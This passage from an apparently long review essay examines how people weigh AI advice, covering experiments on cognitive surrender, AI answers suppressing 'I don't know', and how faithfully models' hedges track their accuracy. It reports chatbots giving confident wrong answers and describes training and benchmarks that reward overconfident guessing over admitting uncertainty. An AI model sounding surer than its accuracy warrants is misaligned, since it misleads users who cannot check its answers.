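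The experiment also made a bad record unusually easy to spot. An adviser who is wrong five times in a row is easy to identify, but a tool that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five answers in a row right, so the office worker would need to check many more than five answers to tell it from a tool that is right 95% of the time. Mild overconfidence is also harder to notice. Sah and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Price and Stone's students, who saw how the stocks performed, still preferred an adviser whose forecasts were only about 15 points too extreme.

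Even if people punish overconfidence when they can see it, advisers may not learn to avoid it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. Advisers exaggerated their confidence to promote themselves, even where others penalised them for it.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

Most people rarely learn whether advice was right, but they may still form some idea of an adviser's record. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use their own opinions as a substitute for feedback. They trust an adviser who often agrees with them, and they give more weight to agreement or disagreement when they feel sure of their own answer.

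The method works under certain conditions. Suppose the office worker answers yes-or-no questions about contracts before asking a tool, and that she and the tool make their mistakes independently. If she is right with probability *a* and the tool with probability *b*, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose a person is right 75% of the time overall. On half the questions she feels sure and is right 95% of the time, and on the other half she is close to guessing and is right 55% of the time. She tries two tools, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but never learns the correct answers.

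| Questions | Agreement with the 90% tool | Agreement with the 60% tool |
|---|---|---|
| Those she is sure about | 86% | 59% |
| Those she is unsure about | 54% | 51% |
| All questions | 70% | 55% |

The better tool agrees with her more often, so she can tell which one to prefer. She would underrate both if she took the agreement rate for accuracy, because a tool loses credit whenever it is right and she is wrong. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the questions she is sure about, where the tools' agreement rates differ by 27 points, compared with 3 points on the rest, so it helps to weight agreement by her confidence. If a tool disagrees with her when she is 95% sure, she should give it a 5% chance of being right, but when she is only 55% sure, she should give it 45% and hardly change her opinion of it.

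If she knows nothing about contracts and guesses, *a* is 0.5 and the formula gives 50% for every tool. If a misconception makes her right only 40% of the time, the formula gives 42% for the better tool and 48% for the worse one, so she will prefer the worse one. This method therefore works worst for the people who most need a way to judge advice.

Shared mistakes can mislead even someone who knows the subject. Suppose she is right on 75 of 100 questions, and the 60% tool makes all 25 of her mistakes and 15 of its own. They agree on the 60 questions that both get right and the 25 that both get wrong, which is 85% in all. The independent 90% tool agrees with her only 70% of the time, so she will trust the less accurate one. Pescetelli and Yeung expect shared mistakes to be common because people often draw on the same sources or hold the same biases, and advisers may also tailor their advice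 to the person receiving it. An AI that picked up a common misconception, or tended to go along with its user, would gain trust in the same way, though their experiments did not involve one.

Their first experiment tested the favourable case. In 500 rounds, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, heard one of four virtual advisers, and then gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other was equally accurate whether saying "I'm sure" or "I think". Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual rounds.

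Overall, participants rated accurate and calibrated advisers more highly and followed them more. The researchers found no reliable difference between participants who had feedback and those who did not, but with 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the group without feedback, advisers' accuracy and calibration clearly affected how far people followed them, but the effects on ratings were only borderline. The experiment shows that people can learn something about advisers without being told who was right, but it does not show that feedback is unnecessary.

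The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy by making each adviser's answers depend on the participant's own. Participants who received no feedback rated advisers who agreed with them 80% of the time as more competent than those who agreed 60% of the time, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far they followed the advice. Even participants who received feedback favored advisers who agreed with them more often, although agreement gave them no information about accuracy beyond the feedback.

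In the third experiment, all three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants favoured the adviser who tended to agree when they were already sure, as confidence-weighted agreement predicts. This preference was reliable against an adviser who agreed evenly, but less clear against one who agreed more when participants were unsure. With feedback, participants rated this last adviser highest and the one who agreed more when they were sure lowest. An adviser who agrees with people when they are already sure tells them little new, and people seem to notice this only when they can see the results.

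Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who judge one another in this way. When feedback was rare and members chose whom to consult based on trust, those who started with the same bias came to rely on each other and stayed biased. The rule they followed works well among people whose mistakes are independent.

### Correcting for a known bias

Even someone who knows an adviser's record has to work out what it implies about the next answer. Stanciu and Fiser give the example of a student who wants help with an equation. Two classmates, Anna and Emma, both scored 70% on the last test, but after taking it Anna expected 100% and Emma expected 60%. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve the equation, and Emma says 70%. If the student corrects for Anna's 30-point overestimate and Emma's 10-point underestimate, Anna's chances are about 60% and Emma's about 80%, so the student should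 ask Emma.

To test whether people make such corrections, researchers had 60 online participants watch two fictional players guess, over 120 rounds, which of two pictures showed a certain alien. In each round, the players marked their confidence on a slider, and participants then saw the right answer. Every 30 rounds, participants also saw a summary of each player's accuracy and average confidence. Participants then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures. They had only the players' answers, which always conflicted, and the players' confidence in them.

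In one condition, an underconfident player faced a calibrated one who was right equally often. Participants should have followed the underconfident player unless the calibrated player was more than 15 points surer. Instead they tended to follow the calibrated player, even when that player was slightly less sure. In the other condition, an overconfident player faced a calibrated one. Participants should have subtracted 15 points from the overconfident player's stated confidence, but on average they subtracted nothing, though individuals varied a great deal.

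The same people did well on an easier version of the problem, in which two players were equally confident but one was right more often. Participants favoured the more accurate player by about 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal 15. They could use a player's record of accuracy, but they did not adjust how they interpreted a player's stated confidence. Someone who reads confidence this way would get little help from the percentages of tool B, the overconfident tool in the earlier example.

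Stanciu and Fiser are cautious about this result. The slider had words at its ends but no numbers, so some participants may not have read it as a percentage scale. The players also had no reason to exaggerate, and people might be more alert to advisers who were competing for their trust. But the correction was about as simple as possible, a constant 15 points, and the researchers had laid out the evidence for it. A chatbot's user would have to work out the correction from occasional mistakes, and it might differ from one topic to another.

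Participants also mostly felt as confident in their own bets as the player they had chosen, and they took almost no account of the other player's confidence. Yet someone who sides with a 90%-sure adviser against an 85%-sure one has good reason to feel torn.

### Starting out too optimistic

People may also start with too high an opinion of an adviser and then learn too slowly from the adviser's results. In three experiments reported in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), participants bet on advisers' predictions about a fictitious stock. Some advisers did better than chance, some no better and some worse. Participants repeatedly saw how the predictions turned out, but they kept overestimating the advisers and bet on them more than their results justified.

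In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two researchers attribute participants' inflated opinions to optimistic initial expectations and confirmation bias, which led participants to give more weight to results that fitted what they already believed. The model accounted for the inflated opinions only when it included both. With optimism alone, people would eventually have learned the truth, and confirmation bias alone would not have pushed their opinions consistently upwards.

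Suppose an investor initially believes that an adviser is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. After each success she moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards 100%, and after each failure only a twentieth of the way towards zero. Her estimate will fall but settle at around 67%, so she will still overrate the adviser however many predictions she takes into account.

Giving participants accurate expectations at the start removed the bias. In the third experiment, Leong and Zaki tried an easier remedy and showed new participants the average star ratings that an earlier group had given each adviser. Those ratings were too high, and the second group became even more optimistic than the first. The office worker may face a similar problem if she asks colleagues how good the chatbot is, because most of them will have checked few of its answers.

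Expectations may be especially high when the adviser is a machine. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said how much they would pay for stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or peers. Participants offered most for the algorithms' forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the experts', although the algorithms forecast no better than the other sources. If the office worker starts with similar expectations of her chatbot, the occasional mistake she hears about may not correct them.

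## The view that having an answer at all displaces doubt

The first two views are about how far someone believes an answer she already has. The third is about an earlier decision, whether she knows enough to give any answer. Before the office worker asked the chatbot, she would have told her manager that she didn't know the notice period and needed an afternoon to read the contract. Once "90 days" is on the screen, she has an answer she can send. According to this view, having a fluent answer matters more than how sure it sounds or how well the tool has done before.

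### Knowing enough to answer

Suppose a right answer gains her *G*, a wrong one costs her *L*, and "I don't know" gains and costs nothing. If she has a probability *p* of being right, answering pays on average when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, she should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure. If the loss from a wrong notice period is nine times the gain from a prompt, correct one, she should wait until she is more than 90% sure.

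An AI's answer could stop someone from saying "I don't know" in two ways. They might believe the answer, so that their confidence rises above the level they require to answer. Or they might be no more confident than before but become willing to answer with less confidence. Only the second is specific to this view, because the AI's tone and track record could also lead them to believe the answer.

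### Adopting an AI's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation, and it can displace both.

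Their three experiments used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, about each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

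In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to a chatbot, which they opened on a little over half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 80% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, and the experiment did not record what participants thought before they opened the chat, so some of those who "followed" it may already have agreed with it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the experiment randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. Participants also accepted answers they could have checked with a little arithmetic, whereas the office worker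 may not be able to check.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who had worked alone, and this rating did not reliably fall when the chatbot got more problems wrong. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, the answers they were surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

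### Deadlines and rewards

The second experiment tested time pressure, which the office worker faces with her noon deadline. Some of its 485 participants had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had as long as they liked. On one problem attempted without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But the limit did not clearly make people more deferential. Those with the limit consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of problems, against 53.9% for those without it, and followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, against 74.6%.

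Time pressure also made good advice more valuable. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure still got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right, well above what people managed alone with unlimited time. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 12.1% right.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective as well as more cautious. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which seeing an answer simply stops people from thinking.

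Participants who received rewards and feedback still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a single problem without it. The gap was about 19 points, versus about 12 in the other group. Rewards and feedback seem to have improved people's thinking in general without reducing how much a wrong chatbot hurt their performance. Because participants received both, the experiment can't show which helped.

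### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people ended up right or wrong, but not whether they declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, made declining to answer their main outcome in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that few people write about online so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually get them wrong.

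In the first experiment, participants with access to the AI could send it any of the questions. People without access declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The live tool failed on about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time, people without access declined 44% and people with it declined 3%.

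The last three experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared beside the question whether or not anyone had asked for it. (The first experiment and its repeat are 1a and 1b.)

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
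|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: with reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: with reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every row, AI has a large effect on how often people decline. Choosing to ask for advice does not cause this effect, because it was just as large when the advice appeared without being requested. This matters outside the laboratory because search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

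Many participants may have done little more than copy the AI's answers. Two of the eighteen stored answers, a green turtle and a white football shirt, match answers the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied the AI every time could therefore expect to score about 11%, and participants with AI scored between 7% and 11% when no money was at stake. They also got fewer questions right than people without AI, so some must have missed questions they would have got right alone.

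Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight, as Yaniv's students did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the film participants often had no answer of their own to weigh against the advice, and answers such as "boar" and "dragon" have no midpoint to choose.

### What money changed

The researchers preregistered the prediction that money would make people decline questions more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In the third, for example, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The proportional increase was much larger with AI, where the share more than quadrupled from a very low base. So there is no sign that people with an AI answer stopped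 responding to the cost of being wrong.

They just didn't respond nearly enough. Based on the averages in the third experiment, a participant without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and one with AI would have lost about 36 cents. A participant who declined all six would have lost nothing.

Having money at stake also made people ask the AI less often. In the second experiment, they requested its answer on 4.93 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.44 without, and in the third, on 4.53 and 5.27. Asking was free, so someone who fully trusted the AI would have had no reason to ask less when the answers mattered more. Some participants apparently had doubts about the AI that they set aside when no money was at stake.

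### Lower standards or higher confidence?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough. Their second experiment, the only one to measure confidence, gives considerable support to a simpler explanation, that AI made people more confident and so they declined less often even with the same threshold. When no money was at stake, mean confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

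People without AI were about 30% confident and about 28% correct, which is close to perfect calibration on average, while people with AI were 76% confident and 10% correct. These figures show that people with AI were overconfident, but not that they needed less confidence to commit to an answer. Showing that would require an experiment in which people with an AI answer were more willing to commit than equally confident people without one.

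People's threshold for answering may not be fixed. Those without AI declined only 17% of questions in the second experiment, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments that involved no money. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. If a rating scale can do that, seeing an AI's answer might too. The researchers leave open the mechanism behind the AI's effect, but the possibilities they list include trust in the AI, a sense that committing to an answer is less risky, and fluency that hides the usual signs of doubt.

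Trust does seem to matter. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. If having an answer were enough to displace doubt, people's opinion of its source should have made little difference.

### The case for deferring

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a usually reliable tool can be sensible, and call surrender "not inherently irrational". Their results support this. The chatbot in their first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people had used the chatbot the same way regardless of its reliability, access would have helped them on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

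Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design answers this objection because the advice was usually wrong, so sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain why people stopped declining. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI would fail. Someone who thought the AI was right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents from each answer she copied and nothing from declining. Copying would make sense given her belief. The belief would be wrong for these questions, though it may have served her well with others.

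That belief is easier to defend with newer models. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They report that all three failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were frequently correct on the others. A participant who had used one of these models for film trivia would have had good reason to expect a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

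The defence has limits. People who rationally trusted the AI would not have asked it less when money was at stake, or needed a reward to think about a problem they could solve. The defence also covers only people who have some reason to think the tool is reliable on the question at hand. The office worker may know that her chatbot writes good emails, but that is little evidence of whether it reads annexes.

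### When the AI gives no answer

If having an answer matters so much, designers could have the AI stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) note that theories of advice-taking assume there is always some advice to weigh. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions without learning who was right. The AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other "No advice available" on two of the first six. That group's instructions had explained that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help.

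The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% switched after using the selective AI and 38.2% after using the one that always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions may have caused some of the difference among those who rated themselves highest, because they gave people a reason to think well of any advice the selective AI gave.

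People who felt competent turned down constant, fluent advice most of the time, which is evidence against a simple version of the view that having an answer displaces doubt. An answer may displace doubt mainly in people who had little other basis for deciding. These figures measure acceptance, and the AI's advice was always sound, so they don't show that the AI's silence protects people from mistakes.

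### Neither study varied the wording

An experiment would have to vary the tone of the answers to show that tone matters less than having an answer at all. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues did this. Shaw and Nave describe the chatbot's wrong answers as "confidently presented". The stored film answers were flat assertions, for example that the turtle in one film is yellow with black patterns on its shell, and none included a warning that the model might not know. Every participant who saw a wrong answer therefore saw a confident one, and the confidence heuristic also predicts that they would follow it.

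The film participants may also have become more confident because the AI sounded sure. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments tracked the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. In an interview with Capraro, IBM Think notes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed and offers no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would help.

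There is some evidence that tone matters even when an answer is present. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged the AI's wrong moves in the puzzle game from the first section, the share that people said they would accept fell from 59% to 34%. People still said they would accept about a third of the wrong moves, so hedging an answer did not have the same effect as giving none.

Both studies also compared an AI's answer with no answer, and neither included an answer from a person or a website. An answer from any source might have had some of the same effect, though Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83%, against 65%).

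### Where the three views disagree

All three views predict that the office worker will send an unhedged "90 days" to her manager if she knows of no reason to distrust the chatbot, but they differ on what would stop her.

| View | If the AI hedges its answer | If people learn that its confident answers were wrong | When people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is a sign of accuracy | They rely on it less, whether it is right or wrong | They go on favouring answers that sound sure | When the answer sounds unsure |
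| Confidence counts until the record contradicts it | They rely on it less at first, then according to how hedged answers have turned out | They stop giving confident answers extra credit | When the answer sounds unsure, or after a confident mistake |
| Having an answer displaces doubt | They rely on it nearly as much, because they still have an answer | They become more careful, but still accept many wrong answers | Seldom once they have an answer, however it sounds |

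Testing hedged answers would distinguish the third view from the other two. If the film experiments had included hedged answers and people had gone back to declining a third of the questions, tone would explain most of the original result. If people had still declined only a few per cent, the third view would have much stronger support. To distinguish the first view from the second, an experiment would need to give people feedback.

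Checking is harder to interpret because people may skip it for reasons that none of the views covers, such as lacking time or access to the contract. The most useful comparison is between people who have the same means of checking but see different wording. The first two views predict that people who see a hedge will check more often, while the third predicts little difference unless the AI withholds the answer.

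## How well an AI's wording tracks its accuracy

People should rely less on hedged answers if the AI hedges mostly when it is wrong. In that case, an "I'm not sure, but" gives the office worker good reason to check the contract. If the AI hedges at random, she would do better to ignore the hedges.

### What a hedge is worth

Suppose an AI answers 100 contract questions, gets 80 right and hedges 20 of its answers. An office worker has a 60% chance of getting any one of the questions right on her own. She follows the 80 unhedged answers and works out the other 20 herself.

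| | If 15 hedged answers are wrong | If 5 hedged answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 80 unhedged answers | 75 | 65 |
| Right among the 20 she answers herself | 12 | 12 |
| Total right | 87 | 77 |
| Total right if she follows every answer | 80 | 80 |

The rule is that she should replace hedged answers with her own only if she is right more often on those questions than the AI is when it hedges:

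change in right answers = number of hedged answers × (her accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong, the AI is right on 25% of them, and she gains 20 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 7 right answers. If 5 are wrong, the AI is right on 75% of them, and she loses 3. She breaks even when 8 are wrong.

A hedge can therefore be informative without being worth acting on. If 5 hedged answers are wrong, the AI is right on 75% of its hedged answers and 81% of the rest. Its hedged answers are slightly riskier, but her own are riskier still. She may also be right less than 60% of the time on the hedged questions, because a clause that is hard for the AI may be hard for her too.

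Now suppose she knows nothing about contracts, and her guesses at a notice period are almost never right. Even if 15 of the 20 hedged answers are wrong, replacing them with guesses would leave her with about 75 right answers instead of 80. But she can also tell her manager she doesn't know when an answer is hedged. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a right answer gains her one point and a wrong one loses her nine. Following all 100 answers would gain her 80 points and lose her 180. Following only the unhedged ones would gain her 75 and lose her 45, so the hedges turn a net loss of 100 points into a net gain of 30.

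She could also take the 20 hedged questions to a lawyer who gets 90% of such questions right. She could then expect 93 right answers, compared with 90 if she asked the lawyer everything, and she would take up much less of the lawyer's time. Badly placed hedges would help her less. If only 5 of the hedged answers were wrong, asking the lawyer about them would bring her total to 83. If she left the hedged questions blank instead, she would still lose more from the 15 unhedged mistakes than she gained.

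### What a model's own uncertainty can reveal

A hedge can help a user only if the model has some internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. The reply then has to express that doubt in words that fit how strong it is, and the user has to read them as meaning roughly that much doubt. Information about the model's doubt can be lost at any of these steps.

Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question several times. If it gives a notice period of 90 days in seven of ten replies and contradicts that in the other three, its confidence in "90 days" is about 70%. Yona and colleagues call a model's wording faithful when it matches this confidence, so a faithful "I'm sure" means that the model would probably give the same answer again.

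An AI's wording can faithfully reflect its confidence even when its answer is wrong. For example, a model that misreads a contract clause the same way every time would be faithful in answering "90 days" without a hedge. Changing the wording could not fix this, because the model behaves the same way when it is right.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Its confidence has an AUC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers too. It would still have to withhold about 28% of them at an AUC of 0.85, and would withhold less than 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more.

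Some researchers conclude that models should hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in a group of answers, about 60% of them are right, and withholding the group would lose those correct answers. This is a good argument when the reader has something to add, such as her own knowledge or advice from a lawyer she can call. If she has neither and faces a deadline, she will probably use the hedged answer anyway, and the hedge will change only how she feels about it.

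### Whether the reply mentions the doubt

A model can have a useful internal estimate of whether it is right and still answer every question without hedging. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. They asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and with a request for a confidence score. A small model trained on people's ratings of hedges converted the wording into numbers. The table gives the AUC for each method, with "I don't know" counted as zero confidence.

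| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When GPT-5 was asked plain questions, as people usually ask them, its wording separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its numerical confidence scores did much better, so some information about its accuracy was available but missing from its wording. Claude Sonnet 4's numerical scores were useless, but its wording conveyed a good deal about its accuracy when it was simply instructed to hedge. Someone who wants to know how sure a chatbot is would therefore have to find out which way of asking works for that model.

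The hedges in the worked example have an AUC of 0.84 when 15 of the 20 hedged answers are wrong and 0.53 when 5 are. These are close to the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 when told to hedge. The comparison is loose because both models answered harder questions than the imaginary AI and could use many degrees of hedging. Still, these two leading models of 2025 differed about as much as hedges worth acting on differ from hedges worth ignoring.

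The instruction to hedge also improved calibration in some models. The average gap between the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4's wording and its accuracy fell from 54 points to 20, while GPT-5's stayed at 47. GPT-5 did better with about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before each answer than with none.

Results on one set of questions don't carry over reliably to others. GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA without any instruction, but 0.54 on NQ-Open, which has easier questions that people typed into a search engine. On SimpleQA's harder questions, it may have gained credit by declining to answer, which the scoring method treats as a very strong hedge.

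### Which words the model uses

For a hedge to show how much doubt there is, as well as whether there is any, a model would have to consistently use "probably" at one level of confidence and "possibly" at a lower one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

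This test is generous because it lets each model use words in its own way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn that "perhaps" meant 90%. But the models' confidence differed little from one phrase to another. The standard deviation across phrases was 16% of the average for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's phrases averaged 80% confidence, for example, most would be within about 6 points of that.

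The meaning of a phrase also shifted with the subject. A reader who learned what each of GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by about 11 points on new questions of the same kind, and by about 26 points on a different set. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, perhaps partly because its phrases differed so little.

Part of this shift tracks how difficult the questions are. The same phrase tended to go with higher internal confidence on sets of questions where GPT-5 was more accurate. An "I think" from the same model may therefore deserve more trust when the fact is easy than when it is obscure, but readers can use this only if they can tell which facts are obscure.

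Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted a plain statement as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. For a reader, the presence of a hedge is probably more informative than the difference between "it's likely" and "I believe".

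Tao and colleagues got good results from some models by telling them to hedge, possibly because their measure gives credit for separating hedged answers from flat ones, which a model can do without choosing its phrases well. In Liu and Cohan's tests, a more elaborate prompt, which told models they had good access to their own uncertainty, made the phrases even harder to tell apart.

A single scale of confidence also leaves out why the model is uncertain. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The office worker could resolve the first doubt by rewording her question, but she would need to check the contract to resolve the second. She couldn't tell which to do from a vague "possibly".

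### How readers interpret the words

Even a well-chosen phrase can mislead some people if they read it differently from others. Suppose an AI says a figure from a contract is "probably" right, and two office workers each want to be 75% sure before they use it. The worker who takes "probably" to mean 60% will check the contract, while the one who takes it to mean 85% will send the figure to her manager.

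Tao and colleagues collected ratings that suggest how large such differences can be. They took 10,000 sentences that they had four AI models write at five levels of confidence. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how confident each sentence sounded from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that the most careful workers had given for that level. They kept about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 sentences still had at least three. If everyone had rated like the careful workers, about two thirds of the ratings should have met the standard.

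Carelessness explains some of the disagreement, since some workers gave a rating of 100 to refusals to answer. But Tao and colleagues accept that careful readers differ too, and that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean either 30% or 70%. They average the remaining ratings, so their results describe a typical reader, who may be quite unlike a given user.

AI models also do not always predict accurately how people will interpret a hedge. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the same sentences, its ratings typically differed from the average human rating by about 14 points, compared with about 7 for their small trained model. So a chatbot that hedges faithfully by its own standards could still sound more or less sure than it should. Convention also affects how people interpret hedges. Readers of Japanese, for example, discounted hedges that they saw as routine.

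### Why training favours confident wording

Some of the confidence in models' wording comes from the text they learn from. Yona and colleagues note that authoritative writing on the internet rarely expresses doubt, so a model trained to continue such text will rarely express it either. They also cite growing evidence that models' internal confidence is well calibrated after this first stage of training, and that later training makes them overconfident.

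In the later stage of training, developers commonly ask people to compare answers and then train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that the reward model learns this preference. A plausible but made-up answer can then score higher than an honest "I don't know".

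This is the confidence heuristic applied during training. Like the office worker, a rater may be unable to check a notice period, and if she picks the surer answer, her choice trains the chatbot to sound sure with other users. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on how raters choose in practice. A developer could weaken the effect by giving raters the correct answers or by telling them to reward answers that honestly admit uncertainty.

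Tests of ability also encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right will score higher on average by answering.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (science) and SWE-bench (programming). Developers pay attention to such scores. Google reported results on both tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

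These tests do more to explain why models are reluctant to abstain than why they sound confident. If a grader looks only at the final answer, "I think it's 90 days" scores the same as "It's 90 days", so hedging neither helps nor hurts the model. Raters' preferences are more relevant to tone, because they can make a hedged answer score lower than a flat one with the same content.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

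Developers cannot teach a model to hedge well just by showing it examples of good hedging. Yona and colleagues explain that such examples are fixed, while the right amount of doubt depends on which facts the model can currently recall. If an example trains the model to write "I don't know" about a fact it can recall, the model learns to express doubt that doesn't match its internal confidence. It might also learn a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Its hedges could then appear to match its internal confidence without depending on it.

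Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, try to avoid this by comparing each answer with the model's own behaviour during training. The model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The researchers then check what share of the scores match the model's internal confidence, estimated from how well its answers agree. They also ask the model to predict that share, and they score the prediction:

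*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

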